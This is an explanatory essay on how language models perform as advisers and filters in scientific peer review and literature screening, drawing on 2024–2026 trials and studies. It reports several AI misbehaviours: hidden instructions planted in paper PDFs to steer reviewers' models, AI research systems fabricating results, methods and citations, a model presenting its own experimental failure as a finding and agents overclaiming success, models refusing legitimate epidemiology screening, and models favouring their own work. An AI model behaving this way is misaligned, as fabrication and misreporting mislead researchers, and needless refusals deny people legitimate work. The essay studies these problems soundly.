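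Other organizers are testing similar tools. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a larger trial in May 2026 of a program that checks review comments for ten common weak objections, such as "This method is too simple". These tools may protect papers from lazy criticism, but they can't help when every reviewer has overlooked a serious error.

### Feedback before submission

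A model can also advise authors before anyone reviews their paper. In January 2026, ICML offered authors feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which found 26 of 29 equation and proof errors in the test described earlier. The tool processed about 4,500 papers, usually in around 30 minutes each, and only the authors saw the feedback.

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 survey responses from authors who used the tool. Of these respondents, 92.1% would use it again and 73.3% rated its feedback mostly or very helpful. Among respondents whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted new experiments.

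These results are more concrete than a rating of thoroughness, although the authors had volunteered for the programme and most didn't answer the survey. The survey also can't show how many errors the tool missed, because authors could report only the ones it had pointed out. Authors know their own paper better than any reviewer does, so they are good judges of the tool's comments and could easily dismiss a false objection.

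NeurIPS offered the same tool before its May 2026 deadline, with better search and a new analysis of each paper's strengths and weaknesses. In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn authors that the tool may flag correct statements and miss flaws. NeurIPS also kept the feedback out of the review process.

If a conference later used the same model as a filter, authors would already have removed the errors the model can detect and left the rest. This is the problem described earlier for generators that revise their drafts.

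### Advice that reviewers were not supposed to use

ICML also ran a randomized trial in 2026 of two rules on reviewers' use of language models. One rule banned the models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors agreed to the second rule for 16,877 papers, and the organizers randomly moved 1,686 of those papers to the ban.

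The rule made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews were about 7% longer where reviewers could use models.

A second comparison used 940 papers that each had a review from someone randomly banned from using a model and another from someone randomly allowed to use one. The average scores were again almost the same, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.07 to 0.07 points.

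The trial could have understated how much using a model changes a reviewer's judgement, because many reviewers disobeyed the rules. A detector classed 48% of reviews from the group banned from using models as human-written, compared with 35% from the other group, a gap of only 13 percentage points. If the rule changed what reviewers did in 13% of reviews, an average effect of 0.07 points could mean a change of about half a point in each of those reviews.

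In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules explicitly prohibited. About 15% had asked a model to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. One reviewer admitted they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

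To catch reviewers who broke its ban on using models, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban. Any model given the file was instructed to include two particular phrases in its answer. The organizers identified 398 offenders who were also authors and rejected 497 of their papers. The trap flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the rate of use that reviewers admitted. It also showed a weakness of using models to filter papers, since an author could hide instructions in a paper in the same way.

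The safety of using a model as an adviser depends on a person forming an independent opinion. If the person's review also comes from a model, the paper may have two model reviews and no human one, even though the conference's records show a human review.

Scores from AI reviews also seem to match final decisions less closely than human scores do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had at least one human and one AI review. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time, counting ties as half. For AI reviews, the figure was 71%. But senior committee members may have ignored reviews they suspected a model had written, which would lower the AI figure even if the scores were sensible.

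In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS is studying how reviewers use a language model that the conference provides. It randomly assigned each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: working without help, questioning a model freely, or using the model with structured guidance. The conference logs every exchange with the model, and area chairs, who oversee the reviews of each paper, assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Only reviewers and authors who consented took part. NeurIPS had not published results by early December 2026.

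The logs could resolve some questions the ICML trial left open, because they record reviewers' prompts and the model's responses. But they won't capture any use of a different model on reviewers' own computers.

### Why success as an adviser is not enough

People who argue for giving models more responsibility often start from the quality of the models' reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Editors and authors had judged the experts' reviews unusually good. King and Worthington note that earlier researchers had at most recommended AI as a supplement to human review.

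Better reviews are a reason to add the model as an adviser, and perhaps to ask for fewer human reviews. Using it as a filter also requires knowing which papers it would have kept from readers, which none of the conference trials recorded. AAAI's system gave no scores or recommendations, so we can't count the accepted papers it would have stopped. The ICLR system commented on reviews, and the Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback only to authors.

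People could also correct the model's mistakes during these trials, so the final decisions reflect how well people and models work together. A committee could make good decisions with a poor model if its members knew when to disregard the model's advice.

Satisfaction surveys and measures of agreement can't detect an error that everyone overlooked, so a model may get top ratings for a review that missed a fatal flaw.

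People would probably also behave differently if the model filtered papers. Reviewers may check a paper less carefully if they know it has passed the model. Authors would have more reason to write for the model, and respondents at both AAAI and ICML raised this concern. These effects may be small while the model only gives advice, but much larger once its approval decides whether anyone reads the paper.

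A conference could test a filter without letting it reject anything. The model would record a decision on every paper, and the organizers would hide these decisions from the committee and later compare them with the committee's own. This would show how many accepted papers the filter would have stopped. It would not show whether the committee was right, and the NeurIPS experiments showed how often committees disagree with each other. It also wouldn't show how people behave when they know the filter can reject papers.

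### Models that discard studies

Systematic reviews allow a more direct test because people have already sorted thousands of studies by written rules. Researchers can have a model sort the same studies and count the relevant ones it would have discarded. Reviewers normally screen studies by title and abstract first, then read the full text of those that remain and exclude more.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tests this on reviews of dangerous pathogens, including Ebola, Lassa and Zika. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London had decided which studies to include. At the full-text stage, for example, they required usable figures, such as an incubation period or a transmission rate, and excluded case studies of fewer than ten infected people.

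The experiment compared three ways of using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI:

| Titles and abstracts | Full texts | Relevant studies kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 81% | 0.77 |
| People | Model | 92% | 0.87 |
| Stage skipped | Model | 89% | 0.73 |

The fully automated version lost 19 of every 100 relevant studies. Skipping the first stage reduced this to 11, so screening by abstract accounted for a large part of the loss. An abstract may not mention the figure that makes a study relevant, and the model couldn't recover a study it had discarded at the first stage.

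The 92% slightly overstates how well human screening works. The answer key was the epidemiologists' final selection, which contained only studies that had passed their own first stage, so that stage could not be counted as missing any. A different group of people would probably have discarded some of these studies, and the original group may have discarded relevant studies that are therefore missing from the answer key. The confidence intervals for the three methods also overlap for most of the pathogens, so the ranking is less certain than the averages suggest.

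Skipping the first stage raised the cost of converting PDFs to text from about $37 to $303 and increased screening time from 4.2 to 9.6 hours. The lower F1 also means that more irrelevant studies got through. People would have to remove these later, when they read them, but they would usually not recover a study that was wrongly excluded. It is therefore often worth letting a filter accept more irrelevant material to avoid discarding something important.

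The choice of model can matter for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, probably because safety filters misclassified epidemiological terms as signs of dangerous intent. The researchers noticed the refusals because they were testing the models, but in routine use, a program that treated refusals as exclusions would discard legitimate research on the most dangerous diseases.

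Screening by written rules is also easier in some ways than peer review. A model can tell whether a study reports an incubation period by finding a number, but judging whether that number is right requires assessing how the researchers obtained it. If a model misses a fifth of the relevant studies when screening, there is little reason to expect it to be a more reliable filter in peer review.

### Models that search the discards

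A model can also screen after people have finished, to look for papers they wrongly excluded. Mohan, Chen and Block (2026), in *Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)*, tried this in a review of research on physical contact between people and social robots. Two researchers had screened about 32,000 titles and abstracts, each taking half. They marked 340 papers as relevant and excluded 31,580.

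Four small language models, all able to run on a desktop computer, then screened the same papers. The program flagged a paper only if all four models called it relevant, which produced 510 flags among the papers that people had excluded. The researchers reread those titles and abstracts and found 39 relevant papers, which raised the total to 379. People had therefore missed at least 10% of the papers that belonged in the next stage.

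The same four models would have been a poor first filter. They agreed to include only 144 of the 340 papers that people had included, so relying on their agreement would have lost 58% of those papers. Gemma, the most inclusive model, kept 98% of the relevant papers but also 92% of the irrelevant ones, so it would have saved people very little reading.

The models were useful in the second role because their mistakes did little harm there. A relevant paper that they overlooked stayed in the review if people had already included it, and an irrelevant paper that they flagged wasted at most a minute of someone's time. At the 30 to 60 seconds per paper that Mohan and colleagues allow, rereading all 510 papers would take between about four and nine hours, or roughly 7 to 13 minutes for each relevant paper recovered.

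The same approach could help a conference or journal that already rejects some papers after a quick human look. A model could search the rejected papers for ones that deserve a second reading, and people would make the final choice. But people would have to look at just as many papers, so this wouldn't solve the workload problem that makes filters attractive.

Nobody reread the other 31,070 excluded papers. The models had flagged 42% of the relevant papers that people found. If they also flagged 42% of the ones people missed, the original screening missed about 92 papers, and around 53 are still missing after the second pass recovered 39. The real number could be higher, because some papers are hard for both people and models to recognize from an abstract. For example, Mohan and colleagues mention a study of therapeutic robots that belongs in their review although its title and abstract never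 refer to social touch. An expert who knew the work would include it, but a model that read only the abstract could easily leave it out.

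## Model reviewers judging AI-written papers

People wrote most of the papers in the tests described so far. The pressure to filter is greatest for AI-written papers, because one AI system can finish several a day. Developers of these systems already use model reviewers to choose ideas, guide revisions and measure progress. They usually check a reviewer against human decisions on human-written papers and then use it on AI-written ones, where it may not work as well.

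### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, automates a machine learning study from the idea to the finished paper. It drops ideas that resemble published work, writes and runs the code, writes up the results and reviews its own paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested the reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. GPT-4o reviewed each paper five times, with rounds of self-correction, and combined the reviews into a decision. Its decisions matched the conference's on 70% of the papers. The paper gives 73% as the figure for human reviewers, although the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed on 77%.

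A newer version runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five independent reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, and a further call to the model acts as area chair and makes the decision. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on papers from 2025, which are too recent to be in the model's training data. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject. The human column comes from the NeurIPS experiment.

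| | Human committee | Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs on par with people. But it reaches the same 66% through opposite mistakes. A second human committee turns down about half of the good papers and lets few of the bad ones in, while the model keeps most of the good papers and lets in about half of the bad ones. (Yamada and colleagues call the second row the false-positive rate, because they count acceptance as the positive result. For a filter that flags bad papers, the false positives are in the third row.)

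Of every 100 papers in the 2025 set, the conference had accepted 44 and rejected 56. The model would pass about 66, including 29 of the rejected ones. Someone who read only what it passed would skip a third of the papers and miss seven or eight accepted ones. On the older papers, the model's plain accuracy was 65%, the same as if it had rejected everything.

Yamada and colleagues then used the reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models. Scores rose with newer models and with more computing time per paper. We can't tell from the scores whether the research improved, the writing improved, or both.

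Human reviewers judged three of the system's papers. The team chose them after checking that the code ran and did what the paper described, and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Because people chose these papers, the result is only weak evidence of whether the automated reviewer would have chosen well.

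Some systems also have the reviewer guide the writing. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a model reviews each version of a paper and the writing model revises it, up to a fifth version. As the paper points out, a better writing model doesn't make this loop reliable if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes. The developers therefore keep a separate set of reviews for evaluation, which the writing model never sees. On 650 ICLR papers, their reviewer matched 76.2% of the conference's decisions when it ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 67.2% on MiniMax M2.7. Its scores had correlations of 0.57 and 0.48, respectively, with the average human rating.

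### Agents4Science

At Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for AI-written papers, human experts saw only the 79 papers that three models had scored highly enough. The experts rejected 31 of these (39%), so the models' approval was a weak guide to what experts would accept.

GPT-5 gave an average grade of 2.30, and a paper with that grade needed an average of 4.85 from the other two models to reach an expert. The organizers had calibrated all three models on older papers from another conference, so, as with The AI Scientist's reviewer, it's unclear how well the calibration applies to AI-written papers. These could differ from human ones in ways that affect a reviewer's grades, for example by combining fluent writing with weak experiments.

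### FARS and its human reviewers

A larger collection of AI-written papers makes it possible to check this. Starting in February 2026, the company Analemma ran its Fully Automated Research System (FARS) in public for 417 hours. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system completed 166 machine learning papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. They published all of them, including the weak ones, so the collection shows the system's ordinary output.

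FARS filters research ideas before turning them into papers. One agent searches the literature and drafts proposals, and a second summarizes the papers it finds. A third criticizes possible directions to remove weak ones early, and a fourth accepts a proposal, rejects it or sends it back for revision. After repeated failures, the system takes the best draft it has. Every accepted proposal becomes a paper without human involvement. Human reviews of the finished papers can show that the filter let weak ideas through, but not whether it rejected good ones.

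Tang and colleagues chose 88 experienced volunteers from 583 applicants to review the papers, and 55 of the 88 delivered 282 usable reviews. The reviewers picked which papers to review, and 26 papers got no review. Unlike most conference reviewers, they had the code, experiment logs and raw results, and had to check the paper's claims against them. Their instructions were not to mark a paper down for being short or reporting a negative result.

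Reviewers rated each paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. About half of the scores (51%) were 0 or 2, 31% were 4 and 18% were 6. None were 8 or 10. Sixteen of the 140 papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, two averaged 6.

On scales from 1 to 4, reviewers gave the papers an average of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. They criticized the experiments in 93% of reviews, most often for covering too few datasets or settings. Presentation scores had the weakest correlation with overall ratings, at 0.45, compared with 0.74 for contribution, so a model reviewer that favors polished writing would be relying on the least informative of the three.

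### What people found in the code

Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 reviews, covering 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Claude Opus 4.6 then sorted the problems that they described in their comments, including those they did not consider violations. The most common types, apart from faults of language or reasoning, were these:

| Problem | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews with a formal violation |
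|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as unfair comparisons | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

A model that reads only the paper could notice a contradiction, and one that searches the web could notice an invented citation. But neither would have much chance of spotting a number that has no source in the experiment logs, or a method that the code doesn't implement. Tang and colleagues argue that current automated reviewers are not built to detect such problems.

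Violations were much more common in reviews with low ratings. Reviewers recorded a violation in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 and in 2.0% of those that gave a 6. A reviewer who finds a fabricated result will usually lower the rating because of it, but a model that hasn't seen the logs has no basis for doing so. Removing papers that such a model scores low is therefore not a reliable way to catch fabricated results. Even people with access to the files did not always agree. One of the three papers that Tang and colleagues present as representative got ratings of 6, 6 and 4, although one reviewer raised concerns about its integrity.

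The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Reviewers reported using a language model in 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish or summarize text. Among papers rated by several people, the ratings were identical for 28% and at most one step apart for another 47%.

### Choosing which FARS papers to read

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) uses model reviews of the first 103 FARS papers to help people decide which ones to open. The scores come from PaperReview.ai, the website of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. AIMC turns the scores and written criticisms into charts that show which weaknesses occur together, how topics change over time and which fields get the best scores.

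One chart for choosing papers plots each paper's review score, which Pal and Mueller call "impact", against a novelty score. The program calculates novelty by dividing 1 by the frequency of each of the paper's keywords in the collection, then averaging the results. A paper with three keywords that occur once, twice and ten times has a novelty score of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.53. Keywords that are rare in this collection raise a paper's novelty score, so an old idea can count as novel if FARS hadn't written about it before.

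The median novelty and the median score divide the chart into four parts. Pal and Mueller recommend papers above both medians for expert review. They also suggest checking papers with unusual ideas and low scores, which a ranking by score would put near the bottom. The tool doesn't hide any papers, so its output is advice, but people who can't read everything could use it as a filter.

Whether it points them to the right papers depends mostly on the model's scores, and these differ a great deal from the human ratings:

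| | Human reviewers | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers rated | 140 | 165 |
| Average rating | 3.23 | 5.00 |
| Papers averaging 6 or more | 11.4% | 1.8% |

The model's average is 1.77 points higher, yet it put fewer papers at or above the acceptance threshold because its scores are bunched together. In Pal and Mueller's sample, 75.7% of the papers scored between 5 and 6. Only three of the 165 papers would have passed with a pass mark of 6, but most would have passed with a mark of 5. When scores are this close, a few tenths of a point can also determine whether a paper lands above the median in AIMC.

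Part of the difference in the last row comes from the number of reviews. A paper with one human reviewer needs only one rating of 6, and only 2.1% of papers with at least two reviews averaged that much. The difference in the averages is harder to explain, because the two groups of papers overlap heavily and the human reviewers were told to be generous to short papers. The human reviewers had also seen the code, which may have lowered their ratings.

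A ranking is useful if it places better papers higher, even if the average score is wrong. Tang and colleagues compare only the averages, which can't show whether the model and the human reviewers preferred the same papers. Both sets of reviews are largely public, so someone could check this. They could also check how many of the papers AIMC recommends had integrity violations. If the model's scores were unrelated to violations, about six in every 20 recommended papers would have one.

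Pal and Mueller warn that errors by the system that wrote the papers and errors by the reviewer may compound. Experts have not yet evaluated the tool.

Tang and colleagues also used the Stanford reviewer to compare FARS with six earlier systems. The AI Scientist's papers averaged 2.29, and those of DeepScientist, the highest-scoring earlier system, averaged 4.13 across only three papers. A model reviewer therefore doesn't give every AI-written paper a good score, but these scores don't establish that FARS does better research, because the reviewer may be responding to the fuller and cleaner papers that newer systems write.

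### Do model reviewers favour AI-written papers?

The high scores for FARS could mean that the Stanford reviewer gives high scores to all papers, or that it favours papers written by a model. Distinguishing between these explanations requires putting human and AI papers through the same review. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. Two DeepSeek models wrote 100 more papers from the same keywords. The writing system predicted the experimental results because running the experiments would have taken too long.

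DeepSeek-R1 reviewed all 200 papers. For each one, it played three reviewers, wrote the authors' replies, let the reviewers update their scores and then gave a final score as area chair. A paper passed if its seven scores averaged at least 6.

| | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Higher score of the pair | 26% | 66% |
| Passed | 49% | 78% |

The remaining 8% of pairs were ties. Li and colleagues report the same preference in three other models that reviewed some of the papers. On three topics, GPT-4o gave the AI papers an average score of 6.17 and the human papers 5.99, so the effect isn't limited to DeepSeek models reading DeepSeek's text.

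To test whether the AI papers were better, Li and colleagues asked 13 people to compare papers without knowing who had written them. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. This is the study's best-known result, but it is weaker than it sounds. The comparison covered only 15 pairs, each judged by two people, and these were the pairs in which the model had most strongly favoured the AI paper and so was most likely to be wrong. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time. Six of the annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three were co-authors of the study.

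However, the test disadvantaged the human papers, because Li and colleagues had removed their figures and appendices to hide who wrote them. The model had preferred the AI paper in all 15 pairs, while people agreed with it only a third of the time. This is good evidence that the model's largest preferences were often wrong, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the human papers across all 100 pairs.

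The AI papers' 78% pass rate may matter more than the comparison, because none of them reported an experiment that anyone had run. The reviewer had done reasonably well in a preliminary check on 100 human-written papers, predicting ICLR's decision 73.7% of the time. That check did not reveal the problem because nearly all researchers who submit to ICLR have at least run their experiments.

### Style, revision and unwelcome topics

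Li and colleagues looked for features that might explain the preference. The AI papers were shorter and repeated words less often, but longer texts tend to repeat more words anyway. In a better test, a model polished human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had polished 40% of the text. Some of that increase may be a fair reward for clearer writing, but the 0.25 gain came from wording alone and is nearly as large as the 0.28 gap between human and AI papers.

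Papers that failed went through up to five revisions based on the model's reviews. After the first revision, AI papers gained 0.30 points on average and human papers 0.36. People who checked the revised AI papers against the reviewers' complaints found improvement on fewer than half of the points that rewriting could address. Many other complaints called for new experiments.

All the AI papers had passed after two revisions, while about 5% of the human papers still hadn't passed after five. Those remaining papers had received middling scores in real peer review, and ICLR had accepted one. Many low-scoring human papers dealt with bias, risks, attacks or the limitations of AI systems. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts got lower scores from the model, although AI papers showed the opposite pattern. The number of papers is small, but the results suggest that a filter might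 hold back research about what goes wrong.

### How leniency can look like favouritism

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, instead studied real submissions, using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted anything above 15% as model-assisted. The model-assisted papers are mostly by people who had help with the writing, not by systems like FARS.

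At first, the ICLR data seem to confirm favouritism:

| Average ICLR rating | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. Adjusting for each paper's research area hardly changed this.

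The two groups of papers are not equally good, so Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review, the extra leniency towards model-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. They then set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and grouped the papers by that rating. Model-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but this gap disappeared for good papers.

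Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. They gained more from model-assisted reviews than other papers did, mainly because a larger share of them were weak. In the same-paper comparison, model-assisted reviews were not significantly more lenient towards model-assisted papers within any quality group.

The evidence is strong against a large preference for papers with some machine-written text, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The four groups contained only 333 model-assisted papers, and a single human rating is a rough measure of quality. A regression comparing different papers also found extra leniency of around half a point for papers of middling quality, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to other differences between the papers.

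### Reviews that a model writes alone

People can correct a model's rating before submitting a review, so Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of papers from the 2025 conferences on its own. At ICLR, it rated human papers 1.62 points higher than people did and model-assisted papers 2.25 points higher. The 0.63-point gap again looks like favouritism towards model-assisted papers.

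But GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. A reviewer like that will seem to favour any group that people rate poorly. For example, a reviewer that gave every paper a 6.5 without reading it would score human papers 1.38 points above the human ratings in the table above, and model-assisted papers 2.35 points above them. It would appear to favour model-assisted papers by almost a full point, though it treated all papers the same. Among accepted papers, where the two groups are about equally good, GPT-4o's apparent preference disappeared.

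For filtering papers, a reviewer that can't tell good ones from bad is worse than one with a known bias. If a model always added half a point to AI-written papers, an editor could subtract it, but an editor can't correct scores that are the same for weak and strong papers.

People who used a model to help with their reviews gave more informative ratings than GPT-4o did alone, but less informative ones than unaided reviewers. Model-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews. A similar gap in the ICLR 2026 data described earlier is partly due to noise in single reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that, among papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, average human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 80% of the time, and average AI scores 75%. Averaging the human and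 AI scores together raised the figure to 88%.

GPT-4o overrated weak papers when it reviewed them, but it was much too strict when it made decisions from other people's reviews. Sharma and colleagues also gave it the human reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it to decide which to accept. It chose 44, all of which the conference had accepted. But the conference had accepted 107, so GPT-4o would have rejected 63 of them, or 59%. A system that chains the two tasks, as many do, could therefore err in either direction, and testing one step doesn't show how the whole system will behave.

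### Models judging their own work

Much of this evidence comes from older models. The research group Epoch AI has tested current models on tasks from its own work, such as planning and carrying out research. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is narrower than a preference for AI-written papers in general, but it is relevant to systems like The AI Scientist, in which a model helps decide which of the system's own results to pursue.

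*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the kind of mistake that such a reviewer would have to catch. In an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A paper based on this experiment could be consistent, with real data and correct arithmetic. A reviewer would need to look at the experiment's settings and ask whether they explained the missing answers.

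Overconfidence makes such papers harder to filter. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test of whether AI agents could discover a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement.

### Why the results conflict

Li and colleagues conclude that model reviewers favour machine-written papers, while Sharma and colleagues conclude that they mostly don't. But the studies used different kinds of papers. A model produced everything in Li's AI papers, including the results, while Sharma's papers were human research with some machine-written text. If reviewers respond to a paper's overall structure, such as how neatly its results fit its argument, Li's papers would benefit much more. A model that predicts its own results may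 also produce tidier ones than real experiments do, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

The two studies also measured quality differently. Sharma and colleagues had human ratings for every paper and could compare papers of similar quality. Li and colleagues had human comparisons for only 15 pairs, so for the other 85 we don't know how much of the model's preference was a mistake.

Leniency towards weak papers can't explain all of Li's results, though. A reviewer that gave every paper about the same score would produce many ties and near-even splits, not a 66% to 26% advantage for the AI papers. Something about those papers raised their scores, and the polishing experiment makes style a plausible part of the explanation. In Sharma's data, however, both kinds of reviewer rated model-assisted papers lower than human papers.

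The studies also used different reviewers. Li's main reviewer was DeepSeek-R1 and Sharma's was GPT-4o, both well behind current models. GPT-5 graded the AI-written papers at Agents4Science harshly, and the Stanford reviewer gave low scores to most earlier systems, so model reviewers do not always favour AI-written papers. Epoch's finding suggests that newer models still prefer their own work, much as model judges often favour similar models when they grade answers to test questions. But that finding concerns models reviewing their own output, which a conference could avoid by choosing a reviewer from a different developer.

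The remedy depends on the cause. If a reviewer favours a certain style, an editor could have every paper rewritten in the same style before the review. If it bunches its scores together, the editor needs a different reviewer, or one that compares papers directly instead of grading them one at a time. Neither change would help with invented results, which passed review in Li's experiment. The FARS reviewers found invented results by opening the code and the logs. A filter for AI-written papers needs those files too, and the generator can supply them with little extra work because it already produced them.

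## Whether related models miss the same errors

A conference that receives a paper written by one developer's model could at least have another developer's model review it. How much this helps depends on how often models from different developers make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from test questions with known answers, because researchers can easily compare thousands of mistakes on them.

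### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If agreement means that both are right or both are wrong, these models should agree on 82% of the questions by chance. Error consistency, a measure first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

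error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 if the mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 if the two models fail on exactly the same questions. For two models that are each wrong on ten questions out of 100:

| Questions both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
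| 1 | 82% | 0 | 10% |
| 6 | 92% | 0.56 | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The last column matters most for a filter. If the models in the middle row were reviewers and the questions were errors in papers, the second reviewer would catch 90% of all errors but only 40% of those the first missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine the measure. Their version, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. Suppose the questions in the middle row have ten options, and the models choose the same wrong option on three of the six questions they both miss. Observed agreement falls from 92% to 89%. Expected agreement is now 81% plus a ninth of 1%, or 81.1%, so CAPA is 7.9 ÷ 18.9, or 0.42.

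CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another does the reverse, their top choices differ although their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, so a near-tie counts as partial agreement.

When one model reviews another's work, it matters whether their wrong answers match. A reviewer that recalculates a result and gets a different wrong number will still flag the generator's number as wrong, while one that makes the same mistake will confirm it.

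### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers behind two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

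Random picking is a low bar, because the people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But neither problem explains why some pairs of models agree more than others. A regression on the characteristics of each pair gives these differences in how often two wrong answers match:

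| Characteristic of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | No data | +7.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On Helm, accuracy therefore mattered about six times as much as a shared developer. Two strong models from rival companies would usually share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

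Better reviewers would still miss fewer errors in total. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the errors and their error consistency is *r*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*). When each reviewer misses 30% and their error consistency is 0.2, 13% of the errors get past both. For the stronger pair in the table above, 6% do. But the second reviewer catches 56% of what the first missed in the weaker pair and only 40% in the stronger pair, so a second opinion becomes less useful as models improve in this way.

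An editor may not know which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two, though it is hard to believe there isn't one.

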